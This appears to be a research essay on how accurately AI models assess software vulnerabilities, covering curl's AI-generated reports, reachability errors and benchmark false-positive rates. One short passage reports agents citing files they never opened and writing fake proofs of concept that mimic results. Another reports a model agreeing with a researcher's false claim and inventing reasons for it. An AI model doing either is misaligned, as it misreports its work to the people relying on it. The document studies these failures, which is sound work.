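Models can still invent functions when given the documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested whether models would use library functions newer than their training when the prompt included the documentation. In 63% of the cases where a model failed to use a newly added function, it invented a nonexistent one, and in the other 37% it ignored the new function. The paper's examples come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

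Somewhat newer models seem to get names right more often than details. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 on libraries that change between versions. The models almost never named a function from the wrong version. When they got a name wrong, they usually gave a real function that wasn't the one the task called for. But when they described a function's parameters, a substantial share of their errors were parameters from another version, which a researcher won't catch by searching for the function's name.

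Both studies measure how well models write code, not how well they explain it. Programmers usually discover an invented function when the code fails to run. Explanations aren't run, so an invented guarantee can go unnoticed until somebody checks it.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

In May 2026 curl's maintainers received the results of a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of their code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The security team spent some hours on the five and accepted one, at low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). They judged another to be just a bug. The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation.

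Stenberg later published the full report, *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026), and it shows how this could happen despite careful work. Each finding had to pass five tests under the heading "no false positives":

- The dangerous value provably comes from outside the program.
- No earlier check blocks it.
- The types of the variables don't rule it out.
- A normal build can reach the code.
- The report states exactly what goes wrong.

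None of the five tests asks whether curl promises the behaviour in the first place.

For example, finding F5 concerns curl's HSTS cache, a list of sites that curl must contact only over an encrypted connection. An application can share one cache among several transfers. Mythos found four places where curl uses the shared list without taking a lock, so two threads could both release the same expired entry. As supporting evidence, it cited the lock that the same function takes for cookies 18 lines earlier.

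That may be an accurate reading of the code, but curl's manual page for the sharing option warns that curl does not support sharing the HSTS cache between concurrent threads. F5 also describes the fix for an older flaw, CVE-2023-27537, as incomplete because it added a lock in only one place. The same fix added the warning to the manual, as a copy kept by Fedora, a Linux distribution, shows. The developers had dealt with the other places by narrowing what curl supports. Stenberg does not name the three documented findings, but F5 is very likely one of them.

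Mythos compared curl's documentation with its code and reported no new problems. According to the log, the comparison covered the `CURLOPT` options. The warning about threads is on the page for `CURLSHOPT_SHARE`, which belongs to a separate group, so the comparison may have missed it.

A library's contract determines whether a flaw belongs to the library or to the application using it, but the danger can remain either way. An application that shared the cache between threads, contrary to the manual, could still corrupt its memory. That vulnerability would be in the application, so a researcher would be right to report it in an audit of the application but not in an audit of curl.

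The finding that the curl team accepted as a vulnerability matches F3 in the log. curl's *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026) explains that some protocols, including several for email, begin unencrypted and switch to encryption later. For these protocols, curl did not compare security settings before reusing a connection. A transfer that required a valid certificate could therefore reuse a connection that an earlier transfer had opened without checking the certificate. Mythos had verified F3 only by reading the source. It had working reproductions for F1 and F4, but the curl team accepted neither as a vulnerability.

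Stenberg nevertheless credits AI analysers with knowing other projects' APIs (the functions a library offers to its callers) well enough to spot misuse, which traditional analysers can't do. Mythos also tested some guarantees instead of recalling them. It built curl with five TLS libraries, which handle encryption and certificates, and tried seven test certificates on each build. Only wolfSSL accepted a certificate for `*`, which matches any host, and only mbedTLS accepted an IP address listed as a domain name. So the explanation "curl checks the server's name" describes a different guarantee depending on which library curl was built with.

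### Contracts written for other tools

These cases don't show how often models get contracts wrong. The closest measurements use formal contracts, which a program can check, and none gives an error rate for ordinary C library functions.

In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), models turned plain-English descriptions of small programming exercises into formal contracts. Depending on the model, between 66.7% and 81.1% of the contracts were sound on the first attempt when checked with a formal verifier. Real libraries are probably harder, because such exercises rarely involve locks, shared memory or ownership. But models may do better on well-known functions such as `snprintf`, because they have seen many descriptions of them.

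A contract can also be correct but leave out what matters. "`snprintf` never writes past the size it receives" is true, but it doesn't help with the example above, where the flaw comes from the return value. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) therefore evaluates correctness and completeness separately, on code from whole repositories. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) includes a C example in which a loop sets ten array elements to zero, but the loop's specification states only that the array contains ten values. That is true, but VeriFast, a tool that proves properties of programs, can't use it to prove that all ten are zero.

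Incomplete contracts matter more when another program relies on them. A static analyser needs a description of what each library call does, often without having the library's source, and people have usually written these descriptions by hand. *DAInfer+* (2026) instead infers them from documentation, in particular which values refer to the same object in memory. It gives the example of a function that takes an item off a stack, where a language model may record the removal but miss that the function returns the same item. An analyser using that description would lose track of the item and could miss code that uses it after it has been freed.

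Other systems ask a model directly. *Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems* (2025) describes two of them. One infers which values each function returns on error. The other, LLift, looks for uninitialised variables in the Linux kernel, using a model's account of what must be true after a call. If such a system wrongly recorded that `snprintf` returns the length it wrote, the analyser could accept every call in the program like the one to `send` above, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window misleads one reader about one call. But a description of `snprintf` is only a few lines long, so an expert could check it against the manual once and correct the analysis of every call.

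## Can models tell whether an attacker can reach the flaw?

A model that knows C and the library's contract can still be wrong about reachability, because the answer often depends on code and settings elsewhere. Take this invented function from a server that reads messages from the network:

```c
#ifdef LEGACY_TAGS
void read_tag(int version, const uint8_t *p, size_t len) {
    uint8_t tag[32];
    if (version < 3)
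        memcpy(tag, p, len);
    /* ... */
}
#endif
```

A model might report that `tag` holds 32 bytes, that `memcpy` copies `len` bytes, that the function never compares the two, and that a remote attacker can therefore overflow the buffer. The first three claims are true, but the last depends on five more facts that no one can establish from the function alone.

### Five links in a reachability claim

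| Link | What must be true | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Call path | Code that handles network messages calls `read_tag`, directly or through other functions. | Only a test program calls it. |
| Compatible conditions | A single run can satisfy every condition along the path. | The only caller requires `version >= 4`. |
| Attacker control | The attacker chooses the data that causes the harm. | The caller always passes a length of 16. |
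| No earlier check | Nothing on the way rejects or shortens the input. | The message parser drops tags longer than 32 bytes. |
| Built and enabled | The software people run includes the function and uses it. | Release builds leave `LEGACY_TAGS` undefined. |

If any link fails, this attack is impossible, even if the rest of the report is accurate. A report with good evidence for four of the five links would score 0.8 on the coverage measure that Ding and colleagues propose, but could still be false. A model that judges each link correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59).

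*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) reproduces a real report of a flaw that an attacker could not reach. In January 2026, a scanner using Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent ten findings to Browser-use, a project that lets AI agents operate a web browser. One was a claim of server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker choose which address a program contacts. Its attack scenario was labelled "Validated" but began with the condition "If TEMPLATE_REPO_URL is controllable". TEMPLATE_REPO_URL is not controllable, because it is a constant in the source code that points to GitHub. Several agents had already reviewed the scanner's findings and removed 23.1% as false positives, but they did not remove this one.

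An attacker may be unable to reach a flaw even when the code contains a complete path to it. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MongoDB 8.2.6, a database that includes a version of the Brotli compression library with a known flaw. MongoDB has code that could call Brotli for network messages, but its default settings list three other compression methods, so an attacker can't reach the flaw in a standard installation. An installation where an administrator had added Brotli to the list would need a separate assessment.

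### A critical alert about the host header

Two companies have published detailed accounts of models getting reachability wrong. Both sell security tools that compete with general-purpose models, so they benefit from publicising such failures.

The first company is Semgrep. Werrett (2025), in *Through a Scanner Falsely*, describes an alert from an AI code reviewer that the company was trying out internally. The reviewer labelled the problem a critical host header injection. A browser's request includes a Host header with the name of the site it wants, and an attacker can put any name there. The code used this header in a way that could influence a redirect address in OAuth, a system for granting one service access to an account on another. The claimed attack went roughly like this:

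1. The attacker gets a request with a false Host header to the application.
2. The application uses the header to build the redirect address.
3. OAuth sends a secret code to that address, which the attacker controls.
4. The attacker uses the code to take over the account.

The attack fails at the first step because Semgrep's infrastructure doesn't accept requests with the wrong Host header. Werrett adds that the OAuth protocol and browser restrictions were also obstacles. The reviewer had found a real weakness in the code, and Werrett agrees that applications should validate the header. But the check that blocked the attack was outside the application, so a model reading only the application's code couldn't see it.

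The alert also came with a curl command to demonstrate the problem. That command should have failed on the live service, but it might well have succeeded on a developer's own copy without the surrounding infrastructure, and seemed to confirm the alert. A reproducer tests reachability only if it runs on a system like the one an attacker would face.

### An upload check that is on by default

The second account, Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence*, concerns OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. OpenEMR's developers had fixed CVE-2022-4506, a flaw that let users upload dangerous types of file. A Checkmarx researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the fix was sufficient. The answer was no, on the grounds that the new code determined a file's type more accurately but never acted on the result, and that the real safeguard, a function called `isWhiteFile`, ran only under certain conditions.

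The condition was a setting called `secure_upload`, which OpenEMR turns on by default. With it on, `isWhiteFile` checks each file's type against a list of permitted types. The fix also skips any file whose type the server can't determine, so the claim that the fix never acts on the result was wrong too. In a standard installation, the check that the model had treated as optional would run on an attacker's file.

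Checkmarx says that the model missed `isWhiteFile`, but the model's answer, which Checkmarx quotes, calls that function "the real guard". The model evidently identified the check but was wrong about whether it would be active. The warning could still matter to a clinic that had turned the setting off, and Checkmarx accepts that reasonable people can disagree about such a case.

The model corrected itself after the researcher told it to read all the relevant files and pointed out the function and the default setting. Because the researcher supplied those facts, the correction doesn't show that the model would have found them alone. In a second test, the same model correctly said that another OpenEMR fix could be bypassed, and one of its two suggested attacks worked. When the researcher falsely claimed that the attack had failed, the model produced a convincing explanation of why, so its agreement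 with a correction is poor evidence that the correction is right.

### How many reported flaws were real?

Two cases can't show how often this happens. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) was an early attempt to measure it. Semgrep ran two coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total, reviewed all 445 findings by hand, and tested most of them on running software. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4, reported 330 flaws, of which 46 (14%) were real. Codex, using o4-mini, reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real.

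Results varied with the type of flaw. Of Claude Code's 38 reports of SQL injection, 2 were correct. To judge such a report, the agent has to follow a user's input through several functions and files and notice any code that makes it safe. Claude Code did better at finding missing permission checks that let one user open another's records, where 13 of its 59 reports were correct. The researchers blame the errors on weak tracking of data between functions and on details lost when the agents condensed their working notes.

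The prompt probably made the results worse. It told the agents that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of a given type and asked them to find every one. An agent inclined to agree with the user would then report flaws even in an application that had none.

The models in that trial are now well out of date. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026), 71% of the flaws reported by Claude Opus 4.8 were real, as were 69% of those reported by GPT-5.5. Semgrep used a different set of programs and a carefully tuned prompt, so the improvement isn't all due to the models. Both models missed around 90% of the known flaws.

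### Warnings from 24 projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared more tools on whole projects, including C and C++ code. The first version appeared in January 2026, and a later revision added two general agents, Codex and Claude Code. The study also covers five specialised detectors that use language models and four traditional static analysers. The researchers ran the tools on 24 active projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, and examined 6,442 of the warnings. The table shows how many warnings were false for some of the tools.

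| Tool | False warnings in C and C++ | False warnings in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 54 (74%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 (specialised) | 395 of 414 (95%) | not tested |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 (specialised) | not tested | 211 of 268 (79%) |
| CodeQL (traditional) | 627 of 729 (86%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |

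Codex's low rate for C and C++ is based on very few warnings, and one more false warning would have raised it from 9% to 14%. Codex also labelled the warnings as real or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and found 94% correct. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings from each tool on each project, which should have included all of Codex's own.

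In a separate test on 110 known C and C++ flaws, Codex found 66 and Claude Code found 65, so Codex didn't get this low rate by ignoring difficult flaws in those languages. In Java, Codex found 99 of 155 flaws and Claude Code found 127. On the 24 projects, Codex made about 32 tool calls, such as searches and file reads, per warning, while Claude Code made about 21. The researchers think this extra checking helps explain Codex's lower error rate, which is plausible, but the two agents also use different models.

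The researchers also sorted 5,896 false warnings from all the tools by cause. In 63%, the tool had misidentified a point in the program that mattered to the claim, often a *source*, where untrusted data enters, or a *sink*, an operation that such data can make dangerous. In another 15%, the tool had not followed the data or control far enough across functions. The 63% figure needs some care because the researchers recorded only one cause per warning and checked for misidentified points first. The older GPT-4 version of IRIS also produced nearly a third of the false warnings.

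The causes were more evenly spread among Claude Code's 103 false warnings. It misidentified a relevant point in 43, stopped following calls between functions too early in 20, overlooked a check or clean-up step in 19, and followed an impossible path in 15. One of the false warnings was about a memory leak in the Linux kernel. The function `create_cache` can fail and return without releasing a resource it has just obtained. Claude Code described this function accurately, but there is no leak because the caller, `zs_create_pool`, responds to the failure by calling a clean-up function that releases the resource.

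Another false warning depended on an impossible build of the text editor Vim. Vim has a separate version of the function `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar` for each of several operating systems, and no single build contains both the Haiku and Windows versions. When one part of Vim called the function twice in a row, a model concluded that the first call used the Haiku version and the second used the Windows version.

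### Paths multiply, and the deciding line may be elsewhere

Some of the difficulty would remain even for a perfect reader of code. Each `if` statement can send a program one of two ways, so *n* independent ones in sequence create

2<sup>*n*</sup> paths.

Thirty independent two-way branches in sequence create more than a billion paths through a program, and loops add more. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will reach a given line, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. This is one reason refuting a reachability claim can take much longer than making one.

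A line of code also may not show which function it calls. C programs often call functions through pointers whose targets depend on earlier events, and other languages have similar features. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) compared calls predicted by models with calls recorded while programs ran. One Java program closes a "directory" that may be an ordinary folder or a zip archive. Claude Opus 4.6 named only the general type, while the recording showed that the program called the archive version. The model also predicted calls on branches the program never took.

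The deciding line is often outside the function being judged. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether 138 vulnerable functions could be recognised as vulnerable from their own code. For 99 of them (72%), it said the verdict needed evidence from outside the function. Of those 99 cases, the evidence was in a called function in 60%, a check made by a caller in 19%, a type definition or constant in 13%, and an earlier step of the data's route in 8%.

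Human reviewers in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that none of 151 vulnerable functions could be judged without further context. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they were also able to invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable. Calling most functions exploitable or safe from their code alone therefore means guessing about the rest of the program.

### What searching and running the code have changed

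By late 2026, researchers commonly gave models tools to find the missing context themselves. An agent can search for every caller of a function, open the build files, and run the program on an input it has made. Other software can narrow the search first. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that finds the functions accepting outside input and follows their calls through the program. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, this reduced 15,232 functions to 390 before the model read any of them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes how such a filter can silently drop a real flaw if the map of calls lacks a connection.

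*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback from running the code helps agents. Each of its 60 tasks, drawn from 16 C and C++ programs, required the agent to write an input that made the program take a particular branch. In one version, the agent could only read the source, while in the other it could also submit inputs and see how close each one came. The table gives averages for seven models, none of them from Anthropic or OpenAI.

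| | Source only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the function containing the branch | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Took the branch, once in that function | 30.8% | 48.4% |
| Took the branch, all tasks | 19.3% | 36.4% |

Satisfying the conditions was harder than finding a route to the function, even with feedback. Feedback helped the best model, Qwen3.8-Max, the least, raising it from 50% to 55%, so stronger models may depend less on it. Every branch in the test was reachable, so the results don't show whether an agent can recognise an unreachable one.

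Another benchmark, *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), does include such cases. It contains 75 cases in which a Python, Java or Go project depended on a library with a known flaw. Experts judged that the flaw affected the project in 22 of them. In 38 of the other 53, the reason was that the project could not reach the vulnerable code. GPT-5.5 gave the correct verdict in 89% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88%, while answering "not affected" every time would have scored 71%. Both models did worse when they also had to give the reason.

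Agents did much worse on C and C++ in the SCARVA tests, published in November 2026. Barsch and colleagues assembled 54 cases, balanced between exploitable library flaws, flaws that the application did not expose, and libraries with no known flaw. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts each possible answer equally, however common it is, so random guessing between two answers would score about 0.5. Working alone, the agents scored between 0.56 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 0.67 (Qwen 3.8). They struggled most with the libraries that had no known flaw, where many hedged or reported a vulnerability that did not exist. Some agents cited sources they had never opened, or wrote a proof of concept that imitated the expected result without triggering the flaw.

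Qwen's score rose to 0.82 when four other agents compared its claims with a log of its actions and sent back criticism. A log can show that an agent made a claim about a file it never read. It is less useful when the deciding fact is outside what the agent could read, as it was for Semgrep's host-header alert. To check such a fact, an agent needs the live system's settings or a realistic copy of the system to test. The fall in Palo Alto Networks' false-positive rate suggests that such information helps.

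## When the bug is real but the security claim is wrong

An attacker may be able to reach a flaw and still gain nothing by triggering it. Whether such a flaw is a vulnerability or just a bug depends on who supplies the harmful input, which security boundary it crosses, what the documentation makes the caller responsible for, and how likely the necessary conditions are. The models of 2026 are much better at finding defects than at deciding which ones are vulnerabilities.

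### Two stray dots in curl

curl's maintainers reached opposite verdicts on two bugs that look much alike. In each, a stray dot in a host name made curl accept something it should have refused. Stenberg describes both.

| | Trailing dot | Leading dot |
|---|---|---|
| What curl wrongly accepts | A cookie from `example.co.uk.` that covers all of `co.uk.` | A certificate for `*.example.com` when the URL names `.example.com` |
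| Who supplies the input | The server sets the cookie. | The user enters the odd name, or a malicious server redirects to it. |
| Boundary crossed | One site can plant a cookie that curl sends to others. | An impostor can pass as the named site. |
| Conditions | The host name ends in a dot, which DNS, the internet's name system, allows. | DNS forbids the name, so its address must come from elsewhere, such as a file on the user's machine. |
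| Verdict | Vulnerability (CVE-2026-8924) | Just a bug |

The conditions required for an attack decided the second case. An attacker would mostly need to be on the victim's system or network already, and curl's disclosure policy assumes that such a person can probably do worse things than attack curl. The reporter disagreed and took the case to MITRE in February 2026. MITRE asked curl's maintainers for their reasons three times and accepted them on June 24.

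The policy also covers responsibilities that the documentation leaves to the caller. If a flaw appears only when an application uses curl in an undocumented way, the maintainers will probably not treat it as a security problem. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos "confirmed" in May were limits of this kind.

Some of the policy's other rules reflect what curl is for. If a malicious server can only crash curl, the maintainers usually treat the crash as an ordinary bug, because the server could already stall the transfer and applications have to cope with crashes anyway. The developers of a web server could reasonably treat a similar crash as a vulnerability, since one client might cut off all the others.

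Unlikely conditions do not always rule out a vulnerability, because the maintainers weigh them against the possible damage. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free, CVE-2026-92392, that OSS-Scanner had helped to find. It works as follows:

1. An application uploads data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, which curl uses by default for secure connections if the server agrees.
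2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to its record.
3. The application releases the record. While cleaning up, curl follows the old pointer and downloads more data, which can land in the released memory.
4. If the data replaces a function's address stored there, curl runs code of the attacker's choosing.

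The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker has to predict how the victim's memory is laid out and fit the attack code into about 23 bytes. The most likely result is a crash. The maintainers still rated the flaw HIGH, their first at that level since October 2023, because a remote server could in principle take over the program during an ordinary upload.

### From fabrication to real bugs

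Most of the reports that curl received before the surge in AI-generated reports were also wrong to claim a vulnerability. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports up to October 2024. The maintainers confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities and judged 19.4% to be ordinary bugs, while 65.3% were neither.

The confirmed share fell to about 5% in the first half of 2025, when AI slop made up around 20% of submissions. According to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At a confirmed share of 5%, the team spent

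1.5 / 0.05 = 30 to 12 / 0.05 = 240 person-hours

for every real vulnerability. AI slop explains only part of the decline, since 75% of submissions were neither slop nor genuine. Stenberg complained of "human slop" too, while suspecting that AI had written some of it.

For months, curl received both good and bad AI-assisted reports. Stenberg's weekly emails for December 13, 20 and 27, 2025, record 27 submissions through HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, of which the maintainers had confirmed two. Yet AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December.

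The curl project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, and moved its security reports to GitHub, then back to HackerOne on March 1. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that from then on, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15 or 16%, and many more of the rest described real bugs. Better models are an obvious explanation, but ending the payments also removed a reason to send in guesses. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

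The number of reports also rose. In April, curl received one every 20 hours on average, compared with about six a month in the years to October 2024. By mid-November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. The share of reports they confirmed held steady, so the increase brought far more real flaws and far more claims to reject.

### Forty-five claims in one email

curl joined OSS-Scanner at the end of October 2026, and the first results arrived on November 5. The email listed 45 vulnerabilities and another 23 findings that the scanner itself classed as ordinary bugs. It rated one of the 45 MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

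| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all LOW | 5 | 11.1% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Backwards | 1 | 2.2% |

The backwards finding was a worse mistake than any of the 36. It treated curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, so a developer who applied its patch without checking it would have made curl less safe.

Stenberg compares the 80% with an average of about 43% "just a bug" among reports earlier in the year. The difference exaggerates how badly the scanner judged security, because it also found real problems more often than other reporters did. A fairer comparison leaves out everything that was not a problem at all. If *V* is the share of reports that are vulnerabilities and *B* the share that are just bugs, then the share of real problems that are vulnerabilities is

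*V* / (*V* + *B*).

| Reports | *V* | *B* | *V* / (*V* + *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2024 | 15.4% | 19.4% | 44% |
| Earlier in 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 26% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 11.1% | 80.0% | 12% |

The middle row is approximate because its two figures come from different months, and many reports from 2026 duplicate one another. Even so, reports to curl now describe a real problem much more often than they used to, though that problem is much less likely to be a vulnerability.

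Curl's higher threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities accounts for part of the last drop. To match the 26% from earlier in the year, curl would have had to accept about 11 of the 41 real problems as vulnerabilities instead of five. The higher threshold therefore explains the whole gap only if it excluded about six findings. That is possible, but Stenberg doesn't say how many it excluded, and he concludes that the scanner was "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

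OpenAI's models may have produced a similar mix. In early June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week working on curl with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg reported 22 issues in his weekly email for June 12, 2026. One became a confirmed vulnerability, and the others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The email doesn't say how many of the 22 the engineer had presented as vulnerabilities, so these figures don't give an error rate.

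### Useful bugs, expensive labels

The November batch was useful for reducing defects in curl, since 41 of its 45 findings (91%) were real problems. A year earlier, curl's maintainers had worked through 809 potential issues from the AI tools of ZeroPath and Aisle and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's weekly email for October 17, 2025. The tools differ, and the earlier lists may have included guesses that OSS-Scanner would have left out, but the gap is large. OSS-Scanner had also helped find the worst curl flaw in three years.

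The batch was much less helpful for deciding what to work on first. Forty of the 45 security claims were wrong, and a security claim creates more work than a bug report does. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists the tasks as verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared, writing an advisory, and discussing it all with the reporter and the security team. Maintainers still have to assess a wrong claim, even though they don't have to write an advisory for it. At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, with one claim in nine confirmed, they would spend between 13.5 and 108 person-hours per confirmed vulnerability. The true figure may be higher, since Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess.

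Reviewing a scan's findings costs more than running the scan. In slides from October 2026, Stenberg quotes the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much. Contrast sells security software, and its labour estimate assumes that someone reviews every finding.

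Accepting a doubtful claim also creates work, mostly for people outside the project. curl's library has around 30 billion installations, so each new CVE entry sends security teams in many organisations to check and update their systems. But the maintainers can't refuse every LOW report, because if they deny a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one.

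The value of the scanner's label also depends on the 23 findings it classed as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote. If none of them is a vulnerability, the scanner at least labelled all five real vulnerabilities correctly. If two or three are, vulnerabilities are about as common among these findings as among those it classed as security problems, and a maintainer would learn almost nothing from the label.

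### Harder to spot than an invented function

A researcher can catch an invented function with a text search. It is harder to catch a model that wrongly calls an ordinary bug a vulnerability, because nearly everything else in its report can be true. The function exists, the line numbers are right and the reproducer triggers the fault. A careful researcher who checks all of this will become more confident in the report, although none of it bears on whether the bug is a vulnerability.

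Whether a bug is a security problem often depends on facts outside the code. Stenberg describes a series of reports in which a model combined curl's options in a sequence that nobody is likely to use, or that fails so visibly that any application developer would notice at once. To reject such a report, the reader has to know how people use curl. A model or a researcher new to the project can read every line of the library without learning this.

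Projects also set different thresholds for severity. Anthropic's guide to Claude Security, a related product, uses "Low" for a flaw of limited impact that requires a login or network proximity plus special conditions beyond the attacker's control. curl uses LOW for problems that are truly hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited, and NONE for those it considers too unlikely to matter. If OSS-Scanner uses a scale like Claude Security's, its ratings could be correct on that scale and still differ from curl's.

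Even the maintainers find some cases hard. On April 17, 2026, Stenberg confirmed a report as a vulnerability, then withdrew the confirmation and called it just a bug, according to his weekly email for April 18. He also says that human reporters have always had trouble telling the two apart. The 36 verdicts are therefore less certain than a finding that a function does not exist. A different team might have judged a few of them differently, but it would have had to change 18 for half of the scanner's claims to be right.

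### Firefox, Apache and the kernel

curl may be an extreme case. Years of audits have removed many of its easier flaws, and it is a client library whose maintainers excuse most crashes. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others were seeing the same flood of good AI-assisted reports, developers from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. That informal poll was about the number and quality of reports, and it doesn't show how often they misjudged security.

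Carlini recalls about 22 CVE numbers from Anthropic's 122 Firefox bugs, or roughly 18% of the real bugs, compared with 12% in curl's November batch. Because the Firefox bugs were selected with a crash test, the 18% reflects how seldom a real memory bug counts as a vulnerability, not how often the model misjudged one. The kernel's security team also reports receiving mostly regular bugs, but gives no figure. Reviewers for Anthropic's Project Glasswing agreed with the model's high and critical ratings about six times in ten, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond curl.

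The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, tried to prevent this error by starting its Claude Mythos 5 scans from each project's threat model, so that maintainers could limit the results to findings within it. In *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the foundation reports few false positives and says the approach kept the scanner from rediscovering documented design decisions. A written threat model could also filter out reports about harmless crashes or misuse of curl's functions. It would help less with the far-fetched combinations of options, because curl's maintainers reject those based on their sense of what users do, much of which is unwritten.

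## Does expertise protect the reader? An experiment with reverse engineers

Jason Clinton's belief in a false report about the Linux sound code is only one case. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether expertise protects a reader. Basque and colleagues recorded 24 experts and 24 novices for a total of 109 hours as the participants worked out what two compiled programs did. Each person analysed one program with a language model and the other without. The study received a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026.

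### Two programs, one with a model and one without

The participants called themselves experts or novices. The experts reported an average of six years of reverse engineering experience, and the novices two. The researchers recruited most participants through their personal and professional contacts.

The programs were RPC and Secrets, which Doria and colleagues later gave to nine models. Each has 26 functions, fewer than 500 lines of C, and flaws that let an attacker read a protected file. Participants read the code in IDA Pro and described in writing how to access the file. They could not run either program or use a debugger. They were randomly assigned which program to analyse with the model.

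A menu in IDA Pro let participants ask the model to summarise a function, identify a known algorithm, rename the function or its variables, look for vulnerabilities, or explain a library call. Each command sent the model the decompiled text of the function on screen. Participants could also type their own questions in a chat window. They could choose GPT-4o, which was the default, or a model of similar age such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made 1,517 queries, 728 by experts and 789 by novices. In more than 80% of these, they asked for a summary or new names, and they used the vulnerability command only 34 times.

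Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. They gave identical scores on 82 of the 96 write-ups. The study's main measure is the

understanding rate = score / minutes spent.

This measure depends on speed as well as understanding. Someone who earns 4 points in 80 minutes has a rate of 0.05 points per minute, while someone who earns 3 points and stops after 40 minutes has a higher rate, 0.075, despite having understood less.

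### Novices gained and experts did not

| Average | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the model | 4.79 | 3.12 |
| Understanding rate without the model | 0.08 | 0.04 or 0.06 |
| Understanding rate with the model | No significant change | 0.07 |

According to Basque and colleagues, the model raised the novices' rate by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 (the percentage comes from unrounded figures). The experts' rate rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. One expert called the model's suggestions hit or miss, but said reading a summary took little effort.

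The size of the novices' gain is uncertain, because the paper gives their rate without the model as 0.04 in one place and as 0.06 where it compares them with experts. A rise from 0.06 to 0.07 would be an improvement of about a sixth.

The researchers also found no significant difference between novices with the model and experts, and concluded that the novices had reached expert level. That conclusion is too strong, because a test for a difference can miss a real gap when the groups are this small. Doria and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, cite this limitation in explaining why they used a different test to compare models with people.

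The scoring may also have favoured the model. Three of the seven facts about RPC and two of the seven about Secrets are names of standard algorithms, which the model was best at supplying. In slides for their conference talk, Basque and colleagues show a dense function made up of shifts and additions, which the model summarised in one sentence as decrypting a 64-bit block using TEA, a small encryption algorithm. A novice who copied that name into the write-up would earn a point that an expert might have earned unaided. The novice would have learned something true and useful, but not necessarily how to find the flaw.

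The model's effect on experts varied between functions, which their overall result does not show. Their viewing time changed significantly on six functions. With the model, they were at least 248% faster on four that implement standard algorithms (TEA, heapsort, Base64 decoding and run-length compression) and at least 314% slower on two custom functions. They also returned to one of the custom functions, a request handler, up to 14 times more often.

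These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper's abstract describes the gain as up to 2.4 times faster. The two programs together also have 52 functions, so separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three significant results by chance. The researchers say they correct for multiple comparisons but give no corrected values for these six. The pattern is still plausible, because GPT-4o was trained on many implementations of Base64 and none of this request handler.

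Basque and colleagues suggest that the experts used the time they saved on familiar code to study the unfamiliar code. That would be a sensible use of a model, but they could equally have spent the extra time checking or recovering from poor explanations, and we can't tell which from viewing times.

### Whose names helped

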